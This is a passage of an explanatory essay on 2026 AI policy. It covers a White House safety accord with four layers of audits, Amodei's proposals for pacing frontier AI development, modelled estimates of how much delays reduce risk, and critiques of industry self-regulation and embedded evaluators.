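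Others worried about who would set the limits. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a few powerful labs in one country would end up agreeing on standards for everyone. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that until companies settled and published their commitments, independent audits would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

### The White House accord

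On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that developers of the most advanced models should have four layers of controls and audits:

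- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

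The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open turning the four layers into law, but for now it creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the White House's terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

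The accord also has no terms on how fast companies may develop AI, so Huang could sign it without changing his mind about pacing. The outside audits might still build some trust between competitors, particularly if each could see that the others had passed. But the companies don't have to publish the results, and if a company keeps them private, its rivals can't tell whether it passed.

The accord's board committee could strengthen liability, even though the accord sets no penalty of its own. Directors who ignore a written warning may have to explain themselves in court after an accident. Like liability itself, this would do little about dangers that fall on everyone.

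### The November essay and the six-week delay

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. A developer must assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, must test the models.
3. Every frontier developer must accept embedded evaluators.
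4. A speed limit must prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Developers must pace the frontier, so that safety and security improve before models pass certain levels of capability.

He also wanted the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both the licensing and the treatment of state laws are much stronger than in the draft bill Anthropic had shown Congress in the autumn.

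Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of data, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future models.

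*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later training run can probably use better methods and make up much of the lost time. The group thinks its estimate slightly understates the delay's effect.

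The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the industry maintained it. Lifland's group estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, even on the generous assumption that it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

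Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimates are not independent confirmation. But the conclusion would hold even with fairly large errors, since twice the estimated delay from a 60-day wait would still be less than the year or two that Amodei wanted.

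The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. In September he compared Amodei's plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon, in thick fog, who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing only to 85 was a closer comparison. Lifland was more encouraging about the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise a method that a law could later extend.

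Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*), so investors did not seem alarmed. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits the estimate that the delay gives up little.

### Li Gan's model of a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, compares voluntary restraint with a common rule that sets one binding limit for every competing developer. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, with safety fixed at 5 percent. Each lab chooses a share for capability research and keeps to it from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

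More research computing brings that day closer, though quadrupling it only doubles the speed. The danger rises with capability and comes both from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger from both. A slower lab therefore has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger.

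A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize, which in the main example is worth three times the rest of a lab's business. Arriving first helps but doesn't guarantee the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

When the three labs are equally advanced, arriving a month earlier adds 2.75 percent to a lab's expected value, with 0.25 points from getting the money sooner and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. Waiting a month would make all three labs safer, but the lab counts only its own third of that benefit. It therefore waits only if the total benefit is at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, no lab gains an advantage over the others and the whole benefit counts, so another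 month is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by just 0.25 percent.

| | Computing used for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
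| One lab adopts the common rule's limit alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | About 20 months at the others | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% on safety, and all race | 75% | About 16 months | 54% |

(The times in the last two rows follow from the paper's formula.)

The common rule in this model maximizes the labs' own expected value, without counting the public's losses. Even so, it nearly stops capability research at first. The labs still finish in 69 months because their computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever they do, growing nearly 3,000-fold over that time.

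The fourth row is probably more relevant to the United States. Amodei accepts that American developers can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which Sacks put at six to nine months. A common rule that adds a year lowers risk by 28 percentage points, compared with 69 for the unrestricted rule. Most of the benefit would therefore depend on China slowing down too.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

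The labs race because they are competing for the prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. These two forces strengthen each other, so the effect of removing one depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

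Gan also calculated the results for a racing risk of 25 percent, which a common rule lowers to about 4 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of that gap if its effect is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second, an average of 44 percent. So a policy that only made the prize less dependent on speed would close most of the gap in the more dangerous case, but might close less than half of it when the racing risk is 25 percent.

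### What one lab, or more safety spending, can do

If only one lab adopts the common rule's limit, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as the one from a common rule. The public benefits, but the restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls to about 1 percent.

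Gan's formulas also show how this affects each lab's expected value. Suppose a lab's ordinary business is worth $100 billion and the prize $300 billion. If all three labs race, each expects about $48 billion. If one holds back, it expects about $38 billion, while its rivals expect about $100 billion each. Under a common rule, each would expect nearly $160 billion. But if the labs had only promised to follow the rule, one that secretly went back to 50 percent would expect about $224 billion, so each would have an incentive to break its promise.

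When labs have to spend more on safety, they respond by racing harder, which offsets part of the benefit. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule, it would be 4 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House accord. The accord's audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but each lab would still gain as much from speeding up.

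Open publication has a much larger effect in the model. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about improving capabilities, each lab's research would move all of them forward together and none could get ahead. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone ordering them to. Gan calls this open source in its ideal form. Delayed publication or secret research would bring back part of the contest. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings. A policy of open publication would be hard to defend based on this result, because it would give every government access to research on building more dangerous AI.

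### Where the calibration fails

Gan assumed the 18 months, so the figure is not evidence of how fast real labs would go. He took it, the 75 percent risk and the number of labs from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The numbers in that example are the group's own judgments. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest looks powerful partly because he had to make it strong enough to produce a speed he had already assumed. He describes the inputs as illustrative.

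For some inputs, no strength of contest produces the assumed 50 percent. One case is when full-speed development takes less than about 13 months, because each month is then so dangerous that a lab is safer finishing quickly. The other is when the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, so many researchers might put the risk below that threshold. Gan replies that an estimate for full-speed development should be higher than a general one. If the risk is below about 12 percent, the labs would still race, but the contest would no longer be needed to explain why.

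In the model, labs also earn nothing from customers during the race. In the case with 25 percent safety spending, they use all their remaining computing power for research. A real company needs revenue from customers to buy its next chips, so it would probably race less hard than the model predicts, and extra safety spending might then reduce the danger by more.

The exact months and percentages therefore shouldn't guide policy. The comparison between one lab and three is more robust, because a lab that slows down alone leaves the prize to its rivals and does little to reduce the danger from their research.

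The model leaves open what a common rule should limit. Gan's rule caps the share of computing power that goes into capability research. Lifland also prefers capping computing for AI research to Amodei's idea of blocking models that pass a capability threshold without enough safety progress. A cap has the advantage that an inspector can measure computing use, while experts will often disagree about whether a model is safe enough. But a company could get round a cap by finding more efficient methods or labelling research as something else.

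### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei believes a company can improve its competitors' behaviour by example. In his account of the "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and attracts researchers who like it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of that practice. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

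The hiring mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. Suppose a rival loses ten recruits because it has no embedded evaluators, and each would have been worth $5 million a year to it. To win them back, it will accept evaluators that cost less than $50 million a year, but not a delay that costs $500 million in sales. Competition for staff can therefore spread cheap practices more easily than slower development. Customers who choose mainly on price and performance add little pressure to adopt either.

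Events in 2026 fit this pattern. OpenAI promised almost immediately to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, and 17 days later six companies endorsed outside audits. Both measures are improvements, but neither slows anyone down. Anthropic's example probably helped bring them about, although the summer's hacking incidents had given every company a reason to act.

Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he thinks even the best current practice is badly inadequate. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. Amodei's evidence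 is his own experience of hiring, so it can't rule this out.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf makes a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had not postponed the sale despite its concern about the pace of AI. Karpf concludes that the AI industry shouldn't shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well.

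Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is too strong. In that same September essay, Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators, and in November he asked for licensed testing and a government power to block models. The claim is a better description of Anthropic's draft bill, which let evaluators certify themselves. Congress has a good reason to write its own rules, since the ones in the bill were weaker than those Amodei called for.

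Karpf's argument about the evaluators is stronger. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also expects poorly paid evaluators to seek jobs at the company they evaluate and well-paid ones to depend on its money. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts.

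Anthropic's June proposals on evaluators' pay and later jobs would reduce both problems, but the company can't impose them on its competitors. It could also break its own promise and revoke the evaluators' access if their findings became too embarrassing. A law could require Anthropic to maintain that access.
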